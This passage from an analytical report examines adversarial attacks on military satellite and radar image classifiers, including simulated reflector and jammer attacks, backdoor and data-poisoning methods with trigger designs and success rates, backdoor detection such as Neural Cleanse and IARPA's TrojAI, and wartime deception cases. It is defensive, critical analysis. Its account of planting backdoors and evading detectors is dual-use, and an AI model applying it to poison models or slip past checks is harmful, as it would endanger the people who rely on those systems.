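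Some attacks described as "physical" have been tested only in simulation. *SAR-PATT* reports a success rate of up to 98 percent "in the physical world", but that figure comes from RaySAR, a program that traces simulated radar rays. The attack changes the surface properties of computer models of a car, a jeep and a van. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) uses the same simulator for what it calls "real physics" adversarial examples. Neither result shows that anyone could manufacture the surfaces.

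Some earlier studies were even less realistic. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) added the simulated echoes of small objects to MSTAR images. Lemeire and colleagues point out that this method could place an object in a vehicle's radar shadow, where no radar pulse would reach it.

In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated a transmitter that sends back an altered version of the radar's pulse. Their program formed an image from this signal and the vehicle's echo, then adjusted the signal's strength, position and other settings based on the classifier's answers. The attacker needs query access and the radar's imaging parameters, but not the classifier's weights. The attack succeeded 91 percent of the time on average across six classifiers, with rates ranging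 from 71 to 99 percent. An ordinary adversarial patch succeeded only 9 percent of the time. Images altered to fool one classifier fooled others at most 76 percent of the time.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes the only one of these newer attacks aimed at a detector. The attack darkens ships in radar images by subtracting a calculated pattern from the pixels. In a white-box test on 100 images, the detector's mAP fell from 98 to 37. It missed 41 percent of the ships, up from 4 percent, and reported about one false ship per image, up from one in 23 images. The researchers placed the pattern using the ships' true positions but placed the older patches at random, so the comparison between them favours the new method.

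They suggest that a jammer could produce this pattern, but they didn't simulate the radio signals. Darkening part of a ship is much harder than adding a bright spot, because the transmitted wave would have to cancel the echo, with its peaks arriving on the echo's troughs. If the wavelength is five or six centimetres, an error of about one centimetre in its path length would undo the effect. A ship at sea also rolls and moves while the radar is recording.

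| Study | Measured | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (RAND) | Vehicles and backgrounds, separately | Reflector's echo and the combined scene |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Vehicles | Reflectors' echoes and their effect on the image |
| *SAR-PATT* | Other vehicles used to train the classifiers | Attacked vehicles and their altered surfaces |
| Zhou and colleagues | Vehicles | Transmitter's signal and the combined image |
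| Zhang, Qin and Wang | Ships | Darkening of the pixels |

Researchers have tested attacks with real objects on other kinds of radar. For example, a few foil-covered objects fooled the neural network behind a car's radar. This is weak evidence about satellites, because a car radar works at short range and doesn't build its picture from a long flight path.

### Does AI make radar easier to fool?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, apart from digital attacks, AI doesn't seem to add any weakness to radar that an opponent would exploit in practice. They think retraining can deal with small reflectors, and large ones are hard to move. A reflector also draws attention to the place it is meant to protect, because it creates a bright spot that simple software can find without a neural network. An analyst may then look at the radar image or order an optical one.

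A counterexample would be an arrangement of reflectors that hid a vehicle from the model but left it plain to an analyst. Lemeire and colleagues' results are a step towards one. If the reflectors worked only by outshining the vehicle, random positions should have worked nearly as well as calculated ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because the random reflectors also had random tilts and some probably looked dimmer. But the gap between 7 and 69 percent is large and suggests that the calculated positions exploit something specific to the classifier. The researchers didn't show the images to any analysts, so it is unknown whether an analyst would still recognize the vehicle.

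If *SRAW-Attack* is right about backgrounds, a reflector on the ground beside a vehicle could make the model misclassify it without covering anything an analyst needs to see. This reliance on backgrounds may be specific to MSTAR, though. A model trained on images of each vehicle in many different places would probably rely less on the background.

RAND's point about bright spots depends on the location. A lone bright spot in an empty desert is suspicious, but a port is full of cranes, containers and lorries whose right angles also create bright spots, so software that flagged every one would be useless there. And because people in RAND's scenario review only what the machines flag, an analyst who would have recognized the vehicle at once might never see the image.

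Retraining helps only after the defenders have found the reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues didn't test their attack against a retrained classifier, so it is unknown how well a new arrangement of reflectors would work against one. RAND's conclusion is fairly convincing for a single reflector in a known position, but too broad as a claim about radar in general. A useful and fairly cheap test would be to park a vehicle in the open, buy commercial radar images of it with and without calculated reflectors, and show the images to both a detector and trained analysts.

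RAND's argument about transmitters is stronger, because jamming also spoils the image for people, as with the radar interference that satellites have recorded over Crimea. A weak, carefully shaped signal would still have one advantage, because analysts can infer from heavy jamming that someone is hiding something. But other sensors may detect even a weak transmitter, whereas a metal reflector gives off a signal only when a radar pulse hits it.

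## Tampering with training data before the classifier is built

Data poisoning corrupts the training data, so that the developers unknowingly build the fault into the model, whereas adversarial patches, fog and reflectors alter the images given to a finished model. If the attacker scatters wrong labels through the training data, the model becomes less accurate, and its owners will probably notice when they test it. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it causes errors only when its trigger appears in an image.

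### Planting a backdoor

Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, planted a simple backdoor. They used EuroSAT, a public collection of about 27,000 small pictures from the Sentinel-2 satellites, sorted into ten kinds of land such as pasture, highway and river. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, which they pasted into 10 percent of the training pictures from every class. They relabelled those pictures "river", then trained a network on the altered and unaltered pictures together. The network handled ordinary pictures normally but labelled almost any picture with the white square as a river.

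The training itself is ordinary, but the loss L that the program reduces now has two parts, in simplified form:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x ⊕ t), river)

The first sum covers the clean pictures and the second covers the poisoned ones. f(x) is the network's output for picture x, y is the correct label, and x ⊕ t is the picture with the trigger pasted in. Fitting the poisoned pictures barely interferes with fitting the clean ones, because clean pictures rarely have a white square in that corner. The network can learn to respond to the square without changing how it labels anything else. The square is also easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned picture, whereas highways vary from picture to picture.

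Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. The trigger success rate is the share of images with the trigger that get the label the attacker wants, although some studies count any wrong label. The attacker needs high clean accuracy as well as a high trigger success rate, because developers may reject a model that does badly on clean images. In Islam and colleagues' main tests, clean accuracy was 93 percent for the network without a backdoor and 91 to 93 percent for the backdoored versions. The trigger worked 100 percent of the time at every size from 2 to 10 pixels wide. The smallest trigger covered 4 of the image's 4,096 pixels.

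Anyone who looked through the training pictures would notice this much tampering, though. EuroSAT's classes are of similar size, so if a tenth of the pictures in the other nine were relabelled "river", nearly half of the pictures with that label would show something else, with a white square in the corner. Islam and colleagues assume that the victim never looks, because it has hired a company to train the model and only checks the result on its own test pictures.

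### Results on overhead images

Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) made the first attempt to tamper with a satellite-image classifier's training data, according to Xu and colleagues. Their work was part of the Satellite Data Poisoning Project at William & Mary's geoLab. They pasted a white square 25 pixels wide into the corner of some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. They tested the network VGG-16 on the UC Merced dataset and on overhead pictures of roads labelled by quality. At UC Merced's 0.3 metres per pixel, the square would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground, about as wide as a small roof.

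The trigger success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending heavily on which classes the researchers paired. White roofs may be part of the reason. If clean training pictures contain plenty of white rectangles with correct labels, the network has less reason to treat one as a signal. A trigger also has to be rare in normal use, as IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* explains, or it will disrupt the model's usual work and make people suspicious. (IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies.)

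A white square is also easy to spot. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, spread the trigger faintly over the whole picture instead. A wavelet transform splits a picture into a coarse version, which holds the broad areas of light and dark, and layers of fine detail. The program splits both the training picture and a trigger image this way, then mixes the two coarse versions:

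c′ = 0.6·c + 0.4·d

Here c comes from the training picture and d from the trigger image. The program then rebuilds the picture from c′ and the training picture's own detail, so the edges and textures stay sharp. The trigger image combined pictures from ten classes, either averaged together or placed side by side in strips.

The researchers poisoned 30 percent of the training pictures and gave each one the next label in the list of classes. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet18, on UC Merced and on AID, a set of 10,000 pictures from Google Earth.

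| Trigger | UC Merced: clean accuracy | UC Merced: success rate | AID: clean accuracy | AID: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square, as in Brewer's study | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Wavelet, averaged image | 92.2% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Wavelet, stitched image | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

The wavelet trigger worked far better than the white square on UC Merced, but only slightly better on AID. UC Merced may have been too small for the network to learn the square trigger. Its training half has about 50 pictures per class, so the network had only about 15 poisoned examples of each. The rule was also harder to learn than "white square means river", because the network had to recognize the true class before it could give the next one on the list.

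The wavelet trigger has a clearer advantage against models that label every pixel. On satellite pictures of Zurich, the white square made a network called PSPNet mislabel about 9 percent of the pixels, while the averaged wavelet trigger made it mislabel 90 percent. The network's score on clean pictures hardly changed in either case.

These success rates count any wrong label, and the comparisons don't show how often a clean network would mislabel the same blended pictures. Replacing 40 percent of a picture's coarse brightness could confuse a network with no backdoor, so some of the errors behind the 88.8 percent figure may come from the blending itself.

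On UC Merced, the white square lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. A developer who has only the poisoned data wouldn't notice the drop, because they don't know that accuracy should have been 96 percent. If the developer also takes the test pictures from the same poisoned collection, many of them will carry the attacker's labels, and predictions that match those labels will count as correct.

Neither trigger is easy to use from the ground. The wavelet trigger alters the whole picture, so the attacker needs access to the image files both before training and when the model is in use. Islam and colleagues put their square in all 13 of Sentinel-2's wavelength bands. One band detects thin, high cloud at a wavelength where water vapour normally hides the ground, so a white sheet in a field would not show up in it. Brewer's square is more practical, but in the experiment it always sat in the corner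 of the picture, whereas a real tarpaulin could appear anywhere in a tile. In 2022, Xu and colleagues still listed physical backdoors in overhead images as an open question.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that turns pictures of everything else into that label. It solves, in simplified form:

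minimize over m and t: L(f(x with t pasted at m), label) + λ·|m|

Here t is the pattern, m marks the pixels it covers, |m| is the size of that patch, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. In a clean model, every label should need a fairly large patch. If "river" needs only a tiny one, someone may have planted a shortcut.

Islam and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and seven other defences against their white-square triggers. Neural Cleanse had its best result on a network called EfficientNet, where it detected the backdoor for five of the nine trigger sizes. Four other detection methods, tested on a different network, together succeeded in 6 of 36 attempts. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that contribute little on clean pictures and then retrains the network, never removed the backdoor. STRIP, which overlays each incoming picture with others and checks whether the label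 stays suspiciously constant, did better, catching the trigger at six of the nine sizes.

The researchers then put the square in only six of the 13 bands, the ones that mattered most for recognizing rivers. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger appears in every band, and in one example its search returned a large patch much like the one it found for a clean model. STRIP now succeeded at three of nine sizes, so the abstract's claim that no method could defend against this attack is too strong, but that success rate still offers little protection. Brewer and colleagues had also found Neural Cleanse unreliable on satellite images, along with activation clustering, which checks whether the training pictures with a given label fall into two distinct groups inside the network.

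IARPA's TrojAI programme studied detection on a much larger scale. From 2020, research teams received sets of models and had to identify which ones had backdoors. The first round covered image classifiers, and later rounds added object detectors and language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model on any images. It is fast and works best on small models, when defenders have a reference set of similar models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful in the competition, especially as the models grew.

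The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. A model whose training pictures always show cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and an opponent can exploit that shortcut just like a planted one. This complicates trigger inversion, because a small patch that flips the label shows that the model has a weakness but not whether anyone planted it. The difference may not matter much to an air force deciding whether to use a model, since it should want to fix the weakness either way. It matters more to someone trying to find out whether a supplier has an infiltrator.

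Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because repairs can damage the model's normal performance and leave part of the backdoor behind. Reese, who managed the programme, was more optimistic about distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reports that he called it a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers.

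TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get models from outside and can't inspect the training data. It did only limited work on finding poisoned images in a training set. According to its report, the outlook is worst for large language models, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. An agency that replaces a fixed-label classifier with a model that describes satellite images in words may therefore make a backdoor harder to find.

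### How poisoned data could get in

An attacker who can change both the images and their labels can repeat the experiments directly, but most ways of tampering with a military training set give the attacker less control.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Pictures and labels | Laboratory attacks on overhead images |
| Outsourced labelling | Labels only | Laboratory attacks on ordinary photographs |
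| Models from outside | The weights | Laboratory attacks on satellite images for finished models, and on general image models for those that the user trains further |
| Objects displayed on the opponent's territory | Pictures only | Argument |

Labelling overhead images is slow, laborious work, which makes public datasets tempting. The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of ways to attack spacecraft, warns that poisoning could also enter through science archives, simulated scenes or the reference data that developers use to check their labels. Operators could then send a model trained on the poisoned data to a satellite as a routine update. An earlier version of the entry argues that an attacker could easily slip poisoned examples into a set of thousands or millions.

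How easily an attacker can hide poisoned pictures depends on how many the attack needs. In a set of a million images, the 10 to 30 percent used by Islam and by Dräger would mean 100,000 to 300,000 poisoned pictures, which would be hard to hide. Reese and colleagues cite attacks in other fields that needed only 1 percent, or even 0.005 percent, which would be 50 pictures. But Lanier and colleagues' rooftop backdoor barely worked at 1 percent. None of these satellite experiments tested whether the pictures would get past a real curator.

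A dishonest labeller who can't paste a white square into the training pictures may still be able to plant a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is something already in the pictures, such as a red car. The attacker only has to mislabel the training pictures that contain it. IARPA gives the example of a model that learns to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. In satellite images, a labeller could mark every launcher beside a blue-roofed shed as a lorry, and the opponent could then build blue-roofed sheds beside its launchers.

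Spot checks should help. Suppose the labeller mislabels 200 pictures and a second person rechecks a random 2 percent of the whole set. The check has only about a 2 percent chance (0.98^200) of missing all 200. But on average it finds only four wrong labels, which could look like careless mistakes unless someone notices that all four pictures have a blue roof.

An attacker can tamper with a classifier more directly through a model that comes from outside the agency. In Islam and colleagues' scenario, a contractor delivers a finished model with a backdoor. An agency might also download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, meaning that it trains the model further on its own images. Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe attacks on image models that survived further training, including one that carried over to several different tasks. *Backdoor Attacks and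 Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also lists fine-tuned models among the settings where researchers have shown that backdoors work. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so an agency that tested such a model only when it arrived could miss the problem.

*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes an attack on overhead-image models that requires no tampering. The attacker studies a public pre-trained model and computes changes to an image that strongly activate one of the model's neurons. The same changes can disrupt models that other people have fine-tuned from it. The attacker doesn't need to see those models or their training data, so an agency could keep all its own images secret and still be exposed through the public model it started from.

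An opponent on the ground controls what the satellite photographs but not the labels. Starck and colleagues describe such an attack, using red stars on armoured vehicles, but only as a thought experiment. Lanier and colleagues' rooftop backdoor is the closest laboratory test because it also left every label correct. However, their patches varied from tile to tile, while an army could put the same marking on every vehicle.

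The share of poisoned data could also understate this risk. Suppose 500 of a million training images show launchers, and all 500 come from one country's bases. That country controls only 0.05 percent of the data but every example of a launcher. If it always parks its launchers under a striped canopy, the model may learn to rely on the canopy to identify them, and the country would have planted a natural Trojan on purpose. Removing the canopies in wartime might then hide the launchers from the model.

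Decoys could give the opponent some control over the labels. If an analyst mistakes an inflatable launcher for a real one, and NGA feeds that judgement back into its systems, a wrong label enters the training data without a break-in. If all the decoys had the same unusual marking, the effect would be close to pasting in a trigger and changing the label. The opponent could later use the marking to produce false reports. The attack would stop working once analysts recognized the decoys, if the agency could trace the training images that showed them and retrain without those images.

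### Reading the data and changing it

Keeping a training set secret limits who can read it (confidentiality), but poisoning changes what is in it (integrity), and the attacker often doesn't need to read the rest of the set. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of backdoors in models for self-driving cars, assumes an attacker who knows only the general task, gathers similar pictures and gets poisoned ones into the training data. A classified dataset is open to the same kind of attack if it includes public images, uses labels from a contractor or shows places that an opponent controls.

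A dataset can have good integrity even if it is public. Its publisher can post a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. Users can then check that their copy matches the original, but a match doesn't show that the original was free of poisoned data. Aerospace Corporation's entry lists training-data integrity as a countermeasure to poisoning and doesn't treat secrecy as a substitute.

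Secrecy hinders a poisoner a little, because an outsider who can't see the training set doesn't know whether the poisoned pictures got in or how many clean ones are mixed in with them. But secrecy also means fewer people can look through the data and notice, for example, that half of the river pictures contain a white square.

Fingerprints and access controls don't help against the striped canopy, because the picture is authentic and the label is correct. The developers would have to test what the model has learned, for example by erasing the canopy from pictures of launchers and pasting it onto empty ground. If the model then misses the real launchers and detects launchers on the empty ground, it has learned to find canopies.

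## What wars have shown so far

In the late summer and autumn of 2023, Russia laid tyres on the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. By October 2024 Russia was doing the same at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, where DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of some Tu-95s. Laying out tyres requires no computation or copy of the target model, but of the wartime tricks it most resembles the printed patches used in the field trials. It is still unclear whether Russia wanted to fool a person, a missile or a classifier.

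### Tyres on bombers

The evidence people usually cite is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in September 2024, she called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes the plane hard for many computer-vision models to recognize (*AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, CSIS, 2024). She didn't mention Russia or missiles in that passage, and she gave no figures.

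The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented Moore's remark as official confirmation of Russia's purpose, which goes further than she did. Her remark is decent evidence that tyres can degrade some models, since someone in her job would probably have heard about tests, but it is weak evidence about what Russia was trying to do.

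The outlet argues mostly from timing. When the tyres appeared, Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles and was starting to use a land-attack version of its Neptune missile. All three reportedly use an infrared camera to find the target at the end of the flight. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* adds that Fighterbomber, a Russian military channel, had called for light shelters over aircraft rather than hardened ones, which suggests more worry about sensors than about explosions. But light shelters are also cheaper and might stop a small drone.

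A conventional image-matching missile doesn't need a neural network. In the simplest version, it carries a stored picture of the target, T, slides it over the live picture, I, and computes a score at each position u:

C(u) = (1/N)·Σ T(x)·I(x + u)

Here x runs over the N pixels of the stored picture, and each pixel is either +1 (bright) or −1 (dark). The score is 1 − 2f, where f is the fraction of pixels that don't match. The missile steers towards the position with the highest score. Twenty tyres, each 70 centimetres across, cover a little under 8 square metres, or about 5 percent of one wing of a Tu-95. If they flipped the pixels they covered, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.9.

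That alone probably wouldn't protect the bomber. But Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a clean outline could now score higher than the real aircraft beside it. This example only illustrates how the two tricks might work together, because actual seekers are more sophisticated and work in infrared, where rubber and metal warm up at different rates. This kind of matcher also has no training data to keep secret. The opponent has to guess the stored picture, which is easy for a bomber seen from above.

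None of these accounts gives a measured effect. Janes (2025) identified four destroyed Tu-95s in a radar image of Olenya taken two days after a Ukrainian drone attack in June 2025. But the losses are little evidence of whether tyres confuse software, because Ukraine used first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by live video.

Moore's main complaint was slow retraining. If it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. She also described a model that its developers update only twice a year, while the enemy has started covering things with tarpaulins. RAND estimated that the US military could develop a countermeasure in days to weeks. Both can be right if engineers can work that fast but the people who notice the change have no quick way to reach them. In that case, an opponent who knows nothing about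 the training data can still stay ahead by changing its equipment's appearance often enough.

### Painted aircraft, blackened ships and dummy launchers

*Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs*, from Forces News, reports other Russian measures described by the UK Ministry of Defence, including dummy aircraft, painted outlines of aircraft and submarines, and warships with their bows and sterns painted black. The ministry said that Russia had also put tyres on the dummies. This is hard to square with the theory that the tyres are meant to stop software from recognizing a plane, because a dummy is useful only if the other side mistakes it for a real plane. The crews may have wanted the dummies to look like the real, tyre-covered bombers, which would make sense if they expected a person to look at the picture.

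About a month later, the ministry published images of fighters painted on the concrete at Kirovskoe airfield in Crimea and said that similar paintings had appeared at 12 or more other bases. Forces News reported that helicopters regularly landed on the paintings, which made it obvious in the images that the fighters weren't real. The War Zone wrote that painted Tu-95s were probably meant mainly to mislead Ukraine when it looked for targets in satellite images, but that this would fail because even commercial images show the difference between a painting and an aircraft. A painted outline has no height, casts no shadow, and looks like flat concrete in radar satellite images.

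Those are judgements about what a person would see, and they don't establish whether an object detector would report a painted fighter. Researchers could test that cheaply by buying images of these bases and running public detectors on them.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether the black paint on Russia's ships is meant to fool people or machines. The ministry said the paint makes a ship look smaller and so less tempting, which implies that a person is choosing targets. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* called it very likely that the same kind of paint was meant to stop Storm Shadow from matching the ship's outline, and noted that the paint schemes appeared at about the time Ukraine started using the missile. Both explanations could be right. The ministry expected that the measures as a whole would probably not reduce Russia's losses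 of aircraft and ships, but this was a forecast rather than a count of actual losses.

Three-dimensional decoys have a better chance against software. In a US Army exercise in late 2020, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was the practice target, so the algorithm was meant to find it, but the result also suggests that an inflatable can pass for a real tank. But Gen. David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that nobody would mistake an inflatable F-35 for a real one any more, and that decoys now have to imitate a unit's daily routine and the signals it gives off.

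Iran's decoys seem to have had an effect in 2026, though the evidence is second-hand. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) relays an April New York Times report about US intelligence assessments. Iran had deployed many decoys, including dummy missile launchers, and American analysts were unsure how many of the launchers that US and Israeli forces had hit were genuine. Some of the dummies probably drew fire, but the report doesn't show whether software or people first mistook them for real launchers.

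The evidence that Iran has fooled attackers with painted decoys is much weaker. Israel released a video of a strike that it said had destroyed an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Patricia Marins, an independent defence analyst, suggested the helicopter might be a painting on concrete, distorted to look solid from one angle. Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?*, a Vietnamese article that relays the news agency Ilkha, says that neither the United States nor Israel has confirmed hitting any painted decoys.

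### The stripes over Crimea

In November 2023, interference spoiled images of Crimea from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite. Naval News' *Russia's Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* describes a disturbed image from the morning of 23 November and a worse one from the following evening, in which the ships in Sevastopol harbour were impossible to make out. The article attributes the interference to Russian jamming. Ships in the harbour were also broadcasting positions about 8 kilometres away, a sign that someone was jamming satellite navigation there. Satim, a company that analyses radar images, said satellites on other frequencies seemed unaffected, though the source of the interference may have been off when they passed.

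Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the interference in Sentinel-1's images wasn't deliberate. Two managers of the satellite mission told Thomas Withington, who wrote the article, that they didn't consider it deliberate and that ground radars quite often contaminate the satellite's data, especially in war zones. Sentinel-1 transmits at 5.405 gigahertz, and many air-defence radars legitimately use the same band. When the satellite passes over one, it picks up that radar's pulses along with its own echoes, which leaves a stripe about 250 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide across the image. Withington thinks the source was probably the 96L6, a search radar in Russia's S-400 air-defence system.

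Withington's explanation seems more likely, because American Patriot batteries have left similar stripes on Sentinel-1 images of the Middle East. Deliberate jamming remains possible, since the satellite's managers can see the interference but can't know what a Russian radar operator intended. Naval News also says the satellite may not have been the main target. Either way, the interference hid the harbour from analysts as well as software, and it isn't evidence of an attack on a classifier.

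| Measure | Likely target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Missiles that match images, according to The War Zone; possibly learned models | Many models struggle, according to Moore, with no figures |
| Painted aircraft | People who study satellite images; possibly missiles | No figures; helicopters gave some away |
| Blackened ships | People, according to the UK ministry; missiles, according to The War Zone | No figures; the ministry expected little |
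| Iran's dummy launchers | People, software or both | US analysts unsure how many real launchers were hit |
| Radar interference over Crimea | Probably none; possibly radars in the same band | Harbour hidden in one image |

### How often the software is right

To detect an attack, defenders need to know how well their system works without one. The public accuracy figures are old and fairly low. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

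Like mAP, these figures combine missed targets with false detections, and the models in use in late 2026 may be much better. But the drop in accuracy in bad conditions is as large as the drop caused by many of the laboratory attacks. If an opponent's pattern halved the system's accuracy for a week, the people monitoring the statistics might attribute the drop to the weather.

A system's own confidence isn't much help in spotting its errors. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an experimental targeting model that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 percent. Raising the confidence threshold would probably not have removed many of the errors. Simpson said the model had been trained on the wrong data, and no opponent had interfered with it.

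The clearest wartime testimony about camouflage comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate about drones, and it doesn't compare camouflaged targets with uncamouflaged ones. Still, Matviyuk sells this technology and has little reason to understate how well it works. His estimate supports RAND's view that an army can do a lot with nets and branches before it needs a computed pattern. He expects autonomous targeting to work well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, and Military Times suggests that Iran's fixed bases may be such targets.

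Officials have said more about the scale of AI-assisted targeting in Iran than about its accuracy. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say the AI-supported systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. But a system can work as intended and still be wrong fairly often. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first weeks, so even a 1 percent error rate would mean 130 mistakes.

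### Minab: a label that nobody updated

In the best-documented misidentification of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US military's target database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings a year later. The misidentification did not involve deception or, as far as the published accounts show, an image classifier.

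An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a comment about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The software used for the comment had no link to the target database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, which had not been published by September. They said staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the list-making that used to take hours. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated information, but the officials couldn't say why they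 expected this. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officers had also ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Former officials told him that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas people had put Minab on a list long before the war. Software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the walls, but normally only if a reviewer noticed something odd and asked for the comparison. Albergotti's claim is plausible for a system set up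 to look for such changes, but Maven, as CENTCOM was using it that month, passed the school along as a target. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says this has already caught some anomalies.

No one deceived the Americans at Minab, but the case suggests how a deception could go unnoticed. A wrong label stayed in the database for years despite clear pictures and several reviews, so the agency might well also miss a false label that an opponent got into the same database, for instance with decoys. Many people first blamed AI for the strike, and the stale entry became the accepted explanation only after weeks of leaks from insiders. An adversarial attack that led to a similar strike could look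 the same at first, and investigators would need the original images and the exact version of the model to tell the difference.

### What governments say they are preparing

The United States has been fairly open about its efforts to make its image models harder to deceive, which include IARPA's research on backdoors and Desert Sentry, a series of CENTCOM experiments that Moore described at the 2024 event. About 100 companies applied to supply image models that an ordinary user could retrain without writing code. CENTCOM chose five companies and planned to give their models to five groups of its staff that October, with no help from the companies' engineers. It wanted to see whether someone who noticed tyres on a wing could label a few pictures and fix the model on the spot.

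American generals have also talked about deceiving an opponent's sensors. Allvin discussed decoys as a way to protect US aircraft, and The War Zone reported renewed interest in camouflage and deception in response to China's growing surveillance, especially from space. Gen. Michael Guetlein, then vice chief of the US Space Force, said in 2024 that the adversary could link many sensors and weapons into one network and threaten US forces at long range. These statements show that US planners expect software to look for their aircraft, but not that the Pentagon has bought computed patterns to hide them.

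Analysts have to infer Russia's intentions from its actions. Painted fighters at 13 or more bases suggest that the idea spread from one headquarters, or at least that base commanders copied each other. However, a general order to use more camouflage would explain this as well as a programme against AI would. Guetlein's remarks about China concern its ability to find American forces, not plans to mislead American software. Chinese universities publish studies such as *SAR-PATT* on fooling radar classifiers, but Australian and American researchers publish similar work, so a paper is poor evidence that a military has bought the technology.

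### Why silence proves little

None of these wartime cases is a confirmed use of a computed adversarial pattern against a reconnaissance classifier. Outsiders have spotted tyres, paint, dummies and perhaps jamming, but an army could have chosen any of these without running an attack on a model.

That is partly because analysts and journalists learn of such tricks from commercial satellite images, where the tyres and painted bombers were obvious. If a pattern did fool a classifier, the opponent who used it wouldn't announce it, and the classifier's owner would have nothing to report unless it discovered the pattern. Even then, the owner would have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would tell the opponent that the pattern had worked and now needed replacing.

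A computed pattern might also be hard to recognize in a photograph. From a distance, the five-colour block patterns that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues simulated could easily pass for ordinary camouflage. An investigator could test a suspected pattern against several detectors, alongside ordinary patterns in the same colours. But if the real target model was not among those detectors, an unusually large effect would be only a hint that the pattern was computed.

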